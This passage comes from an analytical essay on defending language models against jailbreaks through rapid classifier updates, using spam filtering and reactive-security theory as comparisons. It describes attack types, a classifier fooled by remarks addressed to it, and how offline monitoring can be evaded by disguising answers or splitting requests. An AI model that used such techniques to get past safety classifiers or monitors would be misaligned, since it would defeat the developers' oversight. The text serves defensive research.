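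All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests, but guard fine-tuning increased them the least. The comparison somewhat favoured guard fine-tuning, because the harmless requests used for training and testing both came from WildChat. The researchers note that fine-tuning may have improved the classifier partly by fitting it to WildChat requests.

A bigger limitation is that nobody attacked the patched system. The researchers chose the altered forms in advance, whereas a real attacker can see what the patch blocks and try something else. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the method works may design new strategies to exploit it. *FORK* (2026) updated an attacker and a defender in turn on a set of training tasks. The defender made most of its gains in the early rounds, and the attacker kept finding improvements against each new version of the defender.

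The classifier, Llama Guard, also had a weakness that a word-counting spam filter could not have, because it is a language model and tends to follow instructions. The researchers got one of the six strategies past it only by adding remarks addressed to the classifier. Fine-tuning on such prompts can teach it to distrust those remarks, but its ability to understand instructions still gives attackers another target.

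The 2024 results suggest that one example can be enough to block close variants of an attack. They don't show how often a developer would need to patch the classifier.

### How quickly an unpatched classifier ages

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested a jailbreak classifier on later attacks, much as other researchers had tested old spam filters on later mail. The team collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where people posted them and voted on whether they worked. The team had no record of how often people used each jailbreak, so they estimated this from the votes and drew ten jailbreaks a day from a stock of 76.

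A classifier trained only on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly on labels it had assigned itself reduced the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with the false positive rate held at 0.1%. Retraining it weekly on labels from people did no better.

Retraining a classifier on its own labels works when jailbreaks change a little at a time. The classifier still recognises most of the new versions, and training on these prepares it for the next change. This method fails when an entirely new technique appears, because the classifier labels the attack as harmless and is then trained on that mistake. Google's engineers faced a similar problem with spam that users had not reported.

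To find unfamiliar attacks, Piet and colleagues developed a separate check on prompts that had already drawn a harmful answer. The check replaces the harmful question in the prompt with ten others, one at a time, and runs each version through a small language model. If the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the text around the question is probably a universal jailbreak. At a false positive rate of 1%, this check missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained classifier. However, it caught some new kinds of attack that the classifier missed, and the researchers recommend it mainly for flagging possible threats for human analysts.

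The study assumes that attackers do not know about the classifier or do not adapt to it. It therefore measures drift, which Dalvi and colleagues distinguished from deliberate evasion. Its figures also describe 2023, when many people copied the same few jailbreaks from public websites.

### AdaptiveGuard and the automatic trigger

Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer would notice a new attack. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that step in *AdaptiveGuard*. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator with a customer-service chatbot, and built their classifier from GPT-2, a language model small enough to retrain with very little computing power. They trained it on about 19,000 short prompts in ordinary language, some safe and some unsafe.

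The trigger depends on jailbreaks looking strange. The classifier represents each prompt x as a list of numbers, f(x). Yang and colleagues computed the average list, μ, for safe training prompts and another for unsafe ones. The distance between a new prompt and either average is

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

where Σ records how much the numbers usually vary, separately and together. A difference counts for more if prompts rarely differ in that direction. The system takes the distance to the nearer average. If this is greater than for 99% of the training prompts, the system treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and updates the classifier.

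In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the trigger flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply that it also flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. Jailbreaks made up more than half of the test but are much rarer in real traffic. If 100 of 10,000 requests were jailbreaks, the trigger would flag about 95 of them and about 340 ordinary requests. Unless someone checked the trigger's labels, the classifier would learn mostly from false alarms.

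The researchers avoided this problem by testing the updates only with jailbreaks that the trigger had correctly flagged. For each type of attack, they updated the classifier on about 50 examples, one at a time, and measured how many of 50 others it blocked. The classifier reached its best blocking rate after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38), each of which took about 0.6 seconds. Encoded attacks and attacks in a language with little training data took longer than attacks that followed a fixed template.

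A model that learns new material can lose what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on the 954 ordinary prompts stayed at about 85% during the updates, varying by no more than 0.4 percentage points. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier blocks with the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe. Because 640 of the prompts were unsafe, a classifier that blocked all 954 would still score about 80%, assuming the researchers calculated F1 for unsafe prompts in the usual way. When they updated all of the model's weights instead of only the small set that LoRA adds, the score was 80%. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the classifier had started to block nearly everything.

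None of the updates included harmless requests disguised in the same way as the jailbreaks. A classifier that has seen an encoding only in harmful requests may learn to block all text in that encoding. This hardly matters for a toll-road chatbot, since few customers have an honest reason to send it encoded text, but it matters for a general assistant, whose users ask about encoded text every day.

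In a further test, a single classifier learned all ten types of attack in turn. It eventually blocked every test example of each type if it trained on all the available examples. However, the researchers measured each type after the updates for that type, so the test does not show whether the classifier still recognised the first attack after learning the tenth.

### SESG, a system in production

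*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), a system that has updated a commercial classifier at the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies since April 2026. Some of the researchers work at Sangfor, which operates the system. Outsiders can use the nine test sets the team has released, but the team's own account is their only source for what happened in production.

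The first step in SESG is manual. Sangfor's security staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, their own attack exercises, research papers and online forums. They describe each technique and gather at least 30 examples of it. The system also looks for harmful topics that the classifier has never learned about. It groups unusual conversations and sends a group to staff once it contains 30. Customers sometimes notice a missing topic first, such as when a bank reports requests for gambling advice. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation because it makes it harder for attackers to feed false examples into the training data.

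For a new jailbreak, a language model works out rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. Harmless requests are included so the classifier can learn not to block a message for its disguise alone. For a new topic, the model writes harmful requests along with harmless ones on the same subject, such as a question about how banks detect illegal gambling money. Each round produces about 4,000 examples, half of them harmful and half harmless.

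SESG trains on only some of these examples. It runs the old classifier on each one eight times and keeps every example that the classifier ever gets wrong or is uncertain about, along with some of the easy ones. The old classifier tends to make errors in one direction. Before its update, Sangfor's classifier caught only 43% of gambling requests, while for role-play it made the opposite error and blocked 67% of the harmless requests. SESG therefore keeps more of the easy examples on the side that the classifier already handles well, so that correcting one kind of error does not produce the other.

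SESG then trains a new classifier from the base model on the data from all rounds so far. It deploys the classifier if the F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 90%, SESG generates new examples. If it is between 90% and 95%, SESG runs a further stage of training that rewards correct verdicts. After two failures, it hands the threat over to staff.

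The table gives F1 scores for six of the threats, in percent. Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on them.

| New threat | Original classifier | After the update for this threat | After all six updates | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
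| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

Later updates barely reduced the scores on earlier threats, which suggests that retraining on all the old data prevented most forgetting. The final classifier also scored between 92% and 97% on three published attacks that the researchers had reproduced separately, so it had learned more than patterns specific to Sangfor's traffic.

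AdaptiveGuard did reasonably well on the three jailbreak techniques but badly on false claims about territory and dangerous safety advice. Messages of those two kinds were in ordinary language, so the trigger never flagged them and AdaptiveGuard never updated. On the other four threats, the trigger flagged 20 to 60% of the examples, but Ming and colleagues gave AdaptiveGuard all of them. Ming and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, but the result fits how the trigger works, since it detects strange wording and is likely to miss a new harmful topic in plain language.

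A typical round takes about 16 hours: 2 of staff time, 5 to generate the examples, 3 to check and select them, and 6 to train the classifier on eight high-end graphics processors. The additional training stage takes another 8 hours. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat. The researchers say SESG takes about a fifth as long, but this is true only of the threats that took longest by hand, since a fifth of 40 to 90 hours is 8 to 18.

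Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats required an update. Once staff had confirmed the threats, SESG handled 14 of them without further help, while the old process could handle only three or four a month. SESG needed help with the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were also weak in that language. AdaptiveGuard had also been slow to learn an attack of this kind. Proliferation seems to be limited by how well the generating model understands the attack.

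The 14 threats are those for which SESG produced a classifier good enough to deploy. Ming and colleagues do not report how many attacks got through afterwards, or whether attackers changed their methods in response. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it does not cover attacks that build up over a conversation, which were among the six strategies in the 2024 benchmark.

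### How many examples are "a few"

The three systems appear to need very different numbers of examples, but they count different things.

| System | Real examples of each attack | Synthetic examples | What the test contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response (Peng and colleagues) | 1 in the main result, up to 25 in others | 1,000 attempts per strategy | Known forms, and altered forms chosen in advance |
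| AdaptiveGuard (Yang and colleagues) | Median of 2, at most 38 | None | Other prompts made by the same method |
| SESG (Ming and colleagues) | At least 30 | About 4,000 per round, half of them harmless | Live traffic, and reproductions of published attacks |

AdaptiveGuard needed a median of only two updates, partly because the task was easy. Many of the attacks used a fixed recipe to turn different requests into jailbreaks, so two examples closely resembled the 50 in the test. Yang and colleagues did not test altered forms of the attacks. Peng and colleagues did, and got good results from one example, but they also used 1,000 synthetic attempts. Sangfor's 30 examples came with a written description of the technique, and staff had already decided which uses were harmful.

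Each system also started with a lot of training data. Yang and colleagues trained their trigger on more than 17,000 existing jailbreaks, and Sangfor's original classifier was trained on about 200,000 records. A developer with a weaker classifier might need more examples of a new attack.

Even so, all three systems got more from each example than the spam filters of the 2000s did. Twenty reports of "v1agra" trained a naive Bayes filter on one spelling, and it needed new reports for the next. This was workable because spammers sent the same message to millions of people, some of whom reported it. Proliferation substitutes for that volume of reports, provided developers have at least one genuine example and know that it is an attack.

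None of the systems' figures include the time it takes to discover a threat. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours begin when staff start confirming one, and the exposure window may already have been open for some time. If a jailbreak circulates for three weeks before the company hears of it, cutting the update time from 90 hours to 16 shortens the window by only about an eighth.

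## When reacting to attacks is as good as anticipating them

Barth and colleagues proved in 2009 that, under certain conditions, a defender who reacts to attacks can do as well as one who prepares in advance, even though the fastest patch still comes after the first successful attack. Their paper is about company networks, not spam or language models, so applying it to jailbreaks takes some interpretation.

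### Routes, budgets and the return on an attack

Barth and colleagues wrote for the person in charge of a company's computer security, who can't afford to fix every weakness. They represent the company's systems as an attack graph. Each point is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each arrow, called an edge, is a step that takes the attacker from one state to another. An attack is a path along edges from a fixed starting point. Each state has a reward for the attacker, and an attack's payoff is the sum of the rewards along its path.

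The defender divides a budget B among the edges, putting an amount d(e) on edge e. Each edge also has an attack surface, w(e), which measures how hard it is to defend. The attacker has to pay

cost = the sum of d(e)/w(e) over the edges on the path

and the return on attack is the payoff divided by this cost. The defender tries to keep the return low, in the hope that attackers will find something better to do.

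In one of the paper's examples, an attacker breaks into a web server and can then move on to a database. The numbers below are invented but reproduce the paper's results. The web server has a reward of 1 and an attack surface of 9, the database has a reward of 9 and an attack surface of 1, and the budget is 18.

| Budget on web server | Budget on database | Return from attacking the web server only | Return from going on to the database |
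|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 18 | Unlimited, because the attack is free | 0.56 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

The even split is the best fixed defence because protecting only the web server or only the more valuable database leaves the other easy to attack.

### How the reactive defender moves the budget

A defender who knows the whole graph and all the rewards can calculate the best way to divide the budget in advance, but the reactive defender starts out knowing neither. In each round, the defender divides the budget, the attacker (who knows the division) picks a path, and the defender then sees that path and the attack surfaces along it.

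After each attack, the defender shifts budget towards the edges that attackers have used. If n attacks have used an edge, its weight is

weight = (1/β)^(n/w)

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the defender reacts. Each edge gets a share of the budget in proportion to its weight. This is a multiplicative update, because every attack multiplies the weight of the edges it used. Edges that nobody has attacked get nothing.

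Suppose two separate routes, A and B, each have an attack surface of 1, and β is 0.5. Each attack on a route then doubles that route's weight. If attackers use A twice and then B, the weights are 4 and 2, so the defender puts two thirds of the budget on A and one third on B. The table shows the three attacks with a budget of 12.

| Attack | Route | Reactive budget on A and B before the attack | Cost against the reactive defender | Cost against a fixed even split |
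|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 and 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | A | 12 and 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | B | 12 and 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Next | – | 8 and 4 | – | – |

Two of the three attacks cost nothing, because the first use of each route is free. The attackers pay 12 in total, compared with 18 against the even split and 24 against the best fixed defence, which puts everything on A from the start. Their payoffs are the same in each case, so their return against the reactive defender is twice their return against the best fixed defence.

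A smaller β makes the defender react more strongly. With β at 0.01, the same three attacks would put 99% of the budget on A and leave B almost undefended. The theorem's version of the method avoids this by raising β towards 1 as the game goes on. With two known routes, β is about 0.63 after three attacks and 0.90 after a hundred, so each new attack moves less of the budget.

### What the theorem guarantees

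In the worked case, the attackers' return was twice what it would have been against the best fixed defence. Barth and colleagues proved that this ratio eventually falls close to 1. For any ε greater than zero, the total return on attack against the reactive defender is at most 1 + ε times the return against the best fixed proactive defence, if the game lasts enough rounds. This holds for any attack graph with more than one edge and any sequence of attacks, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defender will react. The proactive defender knows the whole system but must choose one division of the budget and keep it.

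The proof uses results from online learning, the study of algorithms that make repeated decisions and learn from each one. Researchers in this field measure an algorithm's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best fixed choice in hindsight. Over T attacks, the reactive defender's average regret is at most

B × √(log|E| / 2T) + B × (log|E| + m) / T

where |E| is the number of edges and m is the average of 1/w. For the two routes above, this is 7.6% of the budget per attack after 100 attacks and 0.6% after 10,000. The free first attacks are part of the last term. Each route can be free only once, so their total cost to the defender is fixed, and it matters less and less as the number of attacks grows.

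The number of rounds needed can be large. By the theorem's formula, it takes about 28,000 attacks to guarantee coming within 10% on two routes, and 2.4 million to guarantee coming within 1%. The paper's introduction suggests that the number grows with 1/ε, but in the theorem it grows with 1/ε². These are worst-case figures, so a defender may do well much sooner.

No reactive method can improve much on this in the worst case. Suppose attackers choose between the two routes by tossing a coin, so that past attacks don't help predict the next one. After 100 tosses, they will have taken the more common route about 54 times on average. A defender with hindsight would have put the whole budget there and made the attackers' costs about 8% higher than any reactive defender could expect to. After 10,000 tosses the difference is 0.8%.

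### How demanding the comparison is

A reactive defender who matches the best fixed defence will still leave attackers with a high return if every possible division of the budget does.

A real proactive defender would usually do worse than the one in the theorem, because nobody knows the whole system or what attackers want. Barth and colleagues describe a system with many targets that are equally easy to defend, only one of which is worth anything to the attacker. A proactive defender who doesn't know which one has to spread the budget evenly. With ten targets, the attacker's return is ten times what it would be against a defender who knew. A reactive defender finds out by watching where the attacks go. This is probably the best argument for reacting to jailbreaks rather than anticipating them, since a developer can list many harmful topics but has little idea which ones attackers will pursue.

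A harder objection is that the theorem compares the two defenders on the same sequence of attacks, but attackers who watch the defence would have attacked a fixed one differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that regret loses much of its meaning when the adversary adapts in this way. An algorithm can even achieve low regret by triggering attacks that every alternative would have handled just as badly.

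The objection is weaker here than one might expect. In the web server example, the even split holds the attacker's return to 1 whichever path the attacker takes. The reactive defender comes within a factor of 1 + ε of that split on any sequence of attacks, so it holds the attacker's return to at most 1 + ε. The theorem leaves open whether a strong fixed defence would have deterred some attacks from the start.

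### What the defender needs

Barth and colleagues say that reacting to attacks does as well as the best fixed defence in their model if two conditions hold. First, no single attack is catastrophic, so the defender can survive several. They give the example of stolen credit card numbers, which are "regrettable but not business-ending". Second, the defender can move the budget without penalty, as when a company reassigns staff from firewall rules to database access. The model also assumes that the defender can observe past attacks.

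Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later relaxed the assumption about observation in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*. In their game, the defender moves first and several attackers respond. The number of attackers, their aims and the number of targets they hit can all change from round to round, and the defender sees only the combined result. Total regret still grows only with √T. A 2015 algorithm for a simpler game with limited feedback had a bound that grew with T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is around 10,000 instead of 1,000.

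A defender may therefore not need the details of every attack. But Chen and colleagues' defender knows all the targets and what each type of attacker gains from them. It also always sees the combined result, whereas a developer doesn't see the result of a jailbreak that nobody notices.

The budget condition is harder to translate, because a classifier has no obvious budget. The budget could be staff time, which a developer can move from one threat to another fairly easily. It could also be the number of harmless requests the developer is willing to block, since learning to catch another kind of attack may mean blocking more of them.

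In the model, strengthening one route means weakening the others. Similarly, the retrained spam filter in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game lost its ability to detect old tricks once spammers had dropped them. Retraining on all the old data, as Ming and colleagues do, seems to avoid most of this loss. Developers may therefore be better off than the defender in the theorem, as long as false positives don't build up.

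### When one loss ends the game

The hardest condition to drop is that no single attack is catastrophic. The proof adds up what attackers pay over all the rounds, so early failures matter less as more rounds follow. In the worked case, the free attack on route B would hardly affect the average after several thousand more attacks. If that attack had destroyed the company, there would have been no more attacks to average over. Barth and colleagues accept this, and write that reactive approaches are "ill-suited" to catastrophic attacks because the defender has no next round in which to use what it has learned.

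The problem remains if each miss has only a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that ordinary online learning adds up the results of each round, while the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each round. A learner's average regret can fall to zero while it keeps making mistakes, each of which could cause a catastrophe.

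Suppose a defender misses √T out of T attacks, and each miss has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Attacks | Missed | Share missed | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | About 2 in a billion |

This defender keeps improving by the usual measure, yet a catastrophe becomes almost certain. Preventing one requires keeping the total number of dangerous misses small, no matter how many attacks there are.

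Arora and colleagues give a starker example. Their adversary looks only at the player's first move. If that move was wrong, the adversary makes the player lose every later round, whatever the player does. The player's ordinary regret is zero, because by then no other choice would have helped. But this player has lost almost everything compared with one who had started differently. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can rule out this kind of loss against an adversary with unlimited memory. If the adversary forgets the player's moves after a fixed number of rounds, the player can learn again, though more slowly.

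A learner can avoid irreversible mistakes by asking before it acts. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. In general, the agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, and the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the agent eventually avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor does, and asks less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also has the agent act alone in familiar situations and ask for help in others.

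Both papers are about an agent that might cause a catastrophe by its own actions. The nearest equivalent for a jailbreak would be holding unfamiliar requests for review before the model answers. This would delay many honest users, because a detector of unfamiliar prompts, such as the one Yang and colleagues built, also flags ordinary ones.

### Between a nuisance and a catastrophe

Many kinds of misuse are worse than spam without being catastrophic. Paul Christiano's post *low stakes alignment* offers a way to think about these cases, although it is about training AI systems to do what people want, not security. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

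Let ρ be the most harm that one bad decision can do, and k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. Christiano's aim is to keep the total loss over T decisions to roughly

ρ × k × √T

Proofs of this type of bound exist only for models simpler than neural networks, but Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something like it to hold for neural networks too. The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining, so a delay ten times as long is about as bad as mistakes that each do ten times the harm.

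For a spam filter, ρ is usually a few seconds of someone's attention, so k can be very large. A developer who halves the time needed for a patch halves ρk, which helps a lot when misuse is moderately severe but does little when ρ alone is unacceptable.

Whether a single attack is catastrophic also depends on what counts as one attack. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* suggested automatically turning newly reported jailbreaks into training data. It assumes that a would-be bioterrorist would need at least hundreds of answers from a model. In that case no single answer is catastrophic, and there are many chances to notice and stop the attack. The post also considers that 1 to 30 very good answers might be enough, which would leave far less time to react.

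The theorem's conditions are sufficient, but Barth and colleagues do not claim they are necessary. If one fails, reaction may still be useful, though the guarantee no longer holds. For example, a patch made after a failed plot can stop the next group from using the same jailbreak, and a strong static defence can make successful attacks rare enough for a slower reaction to handle. The theorem does not cover catastrophic misuse, so the case for reaction there needs other evidence.

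### A gradual cost and a single patch

In the model, each unit of defence budget makes an attack route slightly more expensive, but an attacker who pays the cost always gets through. Barth and colleagues admit that a single patch is different, because the attack works until the developer installs the patch and then stops working. They argue that for someone overseeing a whole company, the combined effect of many patches looks like a gradual increase in the attacker's costs, as in the model.

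This may be a reasonable description of a developer's safeguards as a whole. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak are close to the model's definition of an attacker's cost. But the description is a poor fit for one retrained classifier facing one jailbreak, where the developer needs to know whether a modified version of that jailbreak still gets through.

The model also has the attacker pay for every attack, whereas a universal jailbreak costs a lot to find and very little to reuse. If someone spends $14,000 on one and uses it 1,000 times, each use costs $14, but if the developer patches it after ten uses, each costs $1,400. Fast patching raises the price of each attack much as moving the budget does in the model. This would hurt a criminal who needs thousands of answers to make a profit, but not someone who needs the jailbreak only once and pays $14,000 however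 quickly the patch arrives.

Return on attack also measures only the attacker's gain and leaves out the harm to everyone else. A low return may persuade a spammer to give up spamming, but someone who wants to kill large numbers of people may not care about the expense, and if the attack succeeds, the low return does not reduce the harm to the victims.

### From the theorem to jailbreaks

Peng and colleagues reached similar conditions by thinking about practice. They name four factors that determine how well rapid response would limit real misuse.

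Timely identification means finding a jailbreak before malicious users can exploit it. Developers can encourage this by paying people who report jailbreaks. Monitoring should also work better if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use much the same methods as malicious users. Timely response requires an organisation that can quickly train, test and release an update.

Low-stakes failures give the developer a chance to patch before much harm is done. Peng and colleagues add that it matters whether people tend to try a new jailbreak on something mild, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, before using it for something dangerous. If they do, the developer gets a warning before the jailbreak does serious harm. The last factor is whether the response method generalises to the new forms attackers will use. Developers can improve most of this, but they have much less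 control over how attackers cause harm and how many answers they need to do so.

The two lists overlap a good deal, and together they leave three questions to ask about any kind of misuse.

| In the theorem | In Peng and colleagues' list | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The defender observes past attacks | Timely identification | Does the developer see the attack? |
| The defender can freely move budget to the attacked route, which raises its cost | Timely response, and a method that generalises | Does the patch hold? |
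| No single attack is catastrophic | Low-stakes failures | How bad is one miss? |

A rough formula connects the three:

yearly harm = new working jailbreaks × harmful uses of each before the patch × harm per use

Patches that also block variants of an attack reduce the number of new jailbreaks, and detecting attacks early reduces the number of times each jailbreak is used. If a single use could lead to a mass-casualty attack, the expected number of harmful uses has to stay well below one. Reacting to attacks can achieve this alone only if someone harmless finds each jailbreak first.

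## Whether the defender sees the attacks and can trust the reports

A developer can't patch a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Email providers rarely had this problem, since a spam campaign reached thousands or millions of people who could recognise it and had some reason to complain. Often the only person who sees a jailbreak work is the user who wanted the answer, and that user has little reason to report it.

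### Why spam was easy to notice

Spam is profitable only in bulk. Suppose one recipient in 100,000 buys a $50 product and the spammer keeps a quarter of the price. Sending 200 million messages then earns $25,000, while sending a thousand earns about 12 cents. A spammer who sent few enough messages to escape notice would make almost nothing.

The security company Symantec estimated that there were 230 billion spam messages a day in July 2010, or 90% of all email, according to Scientific American's *Spam Hits Lowest Point Since 2008*. The filtering service MessageLabs stopped more than 21 million different types of spam campaign in 2009, according to Dark Reading's *MessageLabs '09 Report*.

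Recipients also reported spam in large numbers. Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, studied 30 days of reports from a large email provider. Their sample averaged 1.5 million reports of spam a day, along with 30,000 reports of legitimate mail in the spam folder. All the spam reports were about messages the filter had missed. The reported messages fell into about 6,800 groups of nearly identical text, an average of some 220 reports per group, although small campaigns must have had far fewer. Most reports came quickly. Even users whom the researchers had not identified as especially reliable sent 83.5% of their reports within a day of receiving the message.

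Spam traps caught spam without any help from users. Symantec had more than two million decoy accounts, which attracted mail from 20 countries (Symantec, 2007), and it later reported more than five million accounts. Decoys worked because spammers sent mail to any address they could find.

### How often users were wrong

Users made a fair number of mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, cite error rates of 3% to 7% for people who classified messages at researchers' request. The best filters, when trained on accurate labels, had an error rate of about 0.5%.

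One of the higher error rates, 6.7%, comes from SpamOrHam, a website that showed visitors random messages from a public collection of 92,189 emails. Visitors could answer spam, legitimate mail or "I'm not sure" (Virus Bulletin, 2006). Cormack and Kołcz's counts imply that visitors called 10.5% of the legitimate messages spam and 4.2% of the spam legitimate. The counts also imply that two visitors who judged the same message disagreed about one time in ten. The error rate probably overstates how often people misjudge their own mail, because the messages came from the energy company Enron, whose staff would have recognised business correspondence that looked strange to an outsider.

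A provider can remove many random mistakes by waiting for several reports. Suppose each recipient has a 7% chance of wrongly reporting a legitimate message. If it goes to 100 people, about seven will report it, and the chance that 20 or more do so is roughly 2 in 100,000. A provider that acts only after 20 reports would rarely block legitimate mail because of random mistakes.

Real mistakes aren't independent, however. Many people report lawful advertising that they could unsubscribe from, as Zheleva and colleagues point out, so a legitimate newsletter may collect hundreds of reports. Sculley and Cormack (2008) found that mistaken feedback could badly damage some of the leading filters. They could make filters resistant to random errors, but real users' errors remained a difficult problem. Even so, Cormack and Kołcz found that the best filters made fewer errors than the users whose labels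 they had trained on. User labels were accurate enough to be useful, provided there were many of them.

### Why misuse is harder to notice

Someone who asks a model for help with a weapon and gets it has no reason to report the conversation, and the potential victims never see it. Some misuse does reach other people, such as a scam email written by a jailbroken model, and they may report it. But the report goes to their email provider, which usually can't tell which model wrote the email or how the scammer got past the model's safeguards.

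An attacker can also keep a jailbreak private without losing anything. A spammer has to show the advertisement to strangers, but a jailbreaker may get everything he wants from one private conversation. Publishing the jailbreak would only help the developer patch it. This matters more as jailbreaks become expensive, since someone who has spent $14,000 finding one will probably want to keep it from being patched.

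Hosting the model gives the developer one advantage, because every attack passes through its servers. If it keeps records of conversations, it may already have a complete copy of an attack, but finding it is difficult. If the model's weights are public, attackers can run their own copy, where the developer can't see the attacks.

Email providers could learn a lot even from random samples. Hotmail asked volunteers to label randomly chosen messages, including some that it was about to delete. When 80% of email is spam, a random sample of 100,000 messages contains about 80,000 examples of it. But if one in 10 million conversations with a language model is harmful, a random sample of 100,000 conversations has a 99% chance of containing none.

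### One harmful conversation in ten million

The defender could have a program search all the conversations. Suppose it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of the harmless ones, which would be very good performance. The table shows the results for 10 million conversations and for 10 million emails checked by an equally accurate filter. All the numbers are invented.

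| | Email, 80% of it spam | Conversations, 1 in 10 million harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted texts | 8,000,000 | 1 |
| Correctly flagged | 7,200,000 | 0.9 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99.997% | 0.09% |

Although the program is equally accurate on emails and conversations, nearly all its flags are right for emails and wrong for conversations. Axelsson made the same argument about programs that look for break-ins on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system because attacks are so rare among ordinary events.

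For a service with 100 million conversations a day, the program would send reviewers about 10,000 false alarms and nine real cases daily. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take over 830 hours, or about 104 people working eight hours a day. Each reviewer would see a real case roughly once every 12 working days, and might well dismiss it after so many false alarms.

Catching all the harmful conversations instead of 90% would add one real case a day without reducing the false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the program could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11 million harmless conversations.

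A slower and more careful model could check the flags before people do. If it discarded 99% of the false alarms and 10% of the real cases, reviewers would face about 100 false alarms and eight real cases a day, which is manageable. That may be optimistic, because the second model is likely to misclassify the same harmless conversations that the first program did.

Counting flags by account also helps. If false alarms fell at random, an honest user with 20 conversations would have about a one in a billion chance of being flagged three times, so an attacker who needed hundreds of answers would soon stand out. But a virologist or a security engineer may trigger false alarms every day, and an attacker can spread the work over many accounts. Counting flags also does little against someone who needs only a few answers.

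The 90% catch rate is probably too high for a new jailbreak, which may get past the monitoring program as well as the safeguards. But the developer doesn't have to catch every use, because Peng and colleagues could block most variants of a strategy after seeing it once. Suppose the program flags 30% of the uses of a new jailbreak and reviewers have time to read a tenth of the flags. Each use then has a 3% chance of being discovered. The developer would have a 26% chance of finding the jailbreak after ten uses and a 95% chance after a hundred.

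Monitoring is therefore much better at finding popular jailbreaks than ones used only a few times. The calculation also assumes that each use has a separate chance of discovery. If the program can't recognise the technique, it may miss all hundred uses.

### What can replace user reports

The search described above is offline monitoring, in which the developer examines conversations after the model has answered. Nobody is waiting for a reply, so the developer can use slow models and human reviewers, and can read the answer as well as the request. Monitoring can reveal even an attacker who tells nobody about the attack. It may still fail if the attacker disguises the answers or divides the work into questions that each look harmless. Peng and colleagues' benchmark leaves out this difficulty because it used a separate language model to decide which attacks had succeeded and treated that model's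 decisions as correct.

A bounty is a payment for reporting a jailbreak, and Peng and colleagues mention Anthropic's programme as an example. Bounties attract skilled people who want the money more than the harmful answer. They might also attract people who would otherwise sell the jailbreak to criminals, if the developer pays more. Someone planning an attack won't claim the bounty, so the developer can learn the attacker's technique this way only if someone else finds and reports it.

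Developers can monitor public forums with little effort to see what hobbyists are sharing and what less skilled attackers are likely to copy. Piet and colleagues collected most of their jailbreaks from one such website. But developers learn of these jailbreaks at the same time as everyone else, and whoever found a jailbreak may have used it for weeks before posting it.

Threat intelligence is information about attackers from outside the developer's own service, such as from the police, security companies or criminal marketplaces. It seems most useful against organised groups. Someone who sells access to jailbroken models has to find customers, and an investigator can pose as one, much as a spam trap uses an address that looks like a real recipient's. A small group that shares its methods with nobody is much harder to find this way.

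Using several channels should help, since a jailbreak that monitoring misses may turn up on a forum. But an attacker who works alone and uses a private jailbreak only a few times could avoid every channel except monitoring, which is weakest when there are few uses to find.

### Do harmless and malicious users find the same jailbreaks?

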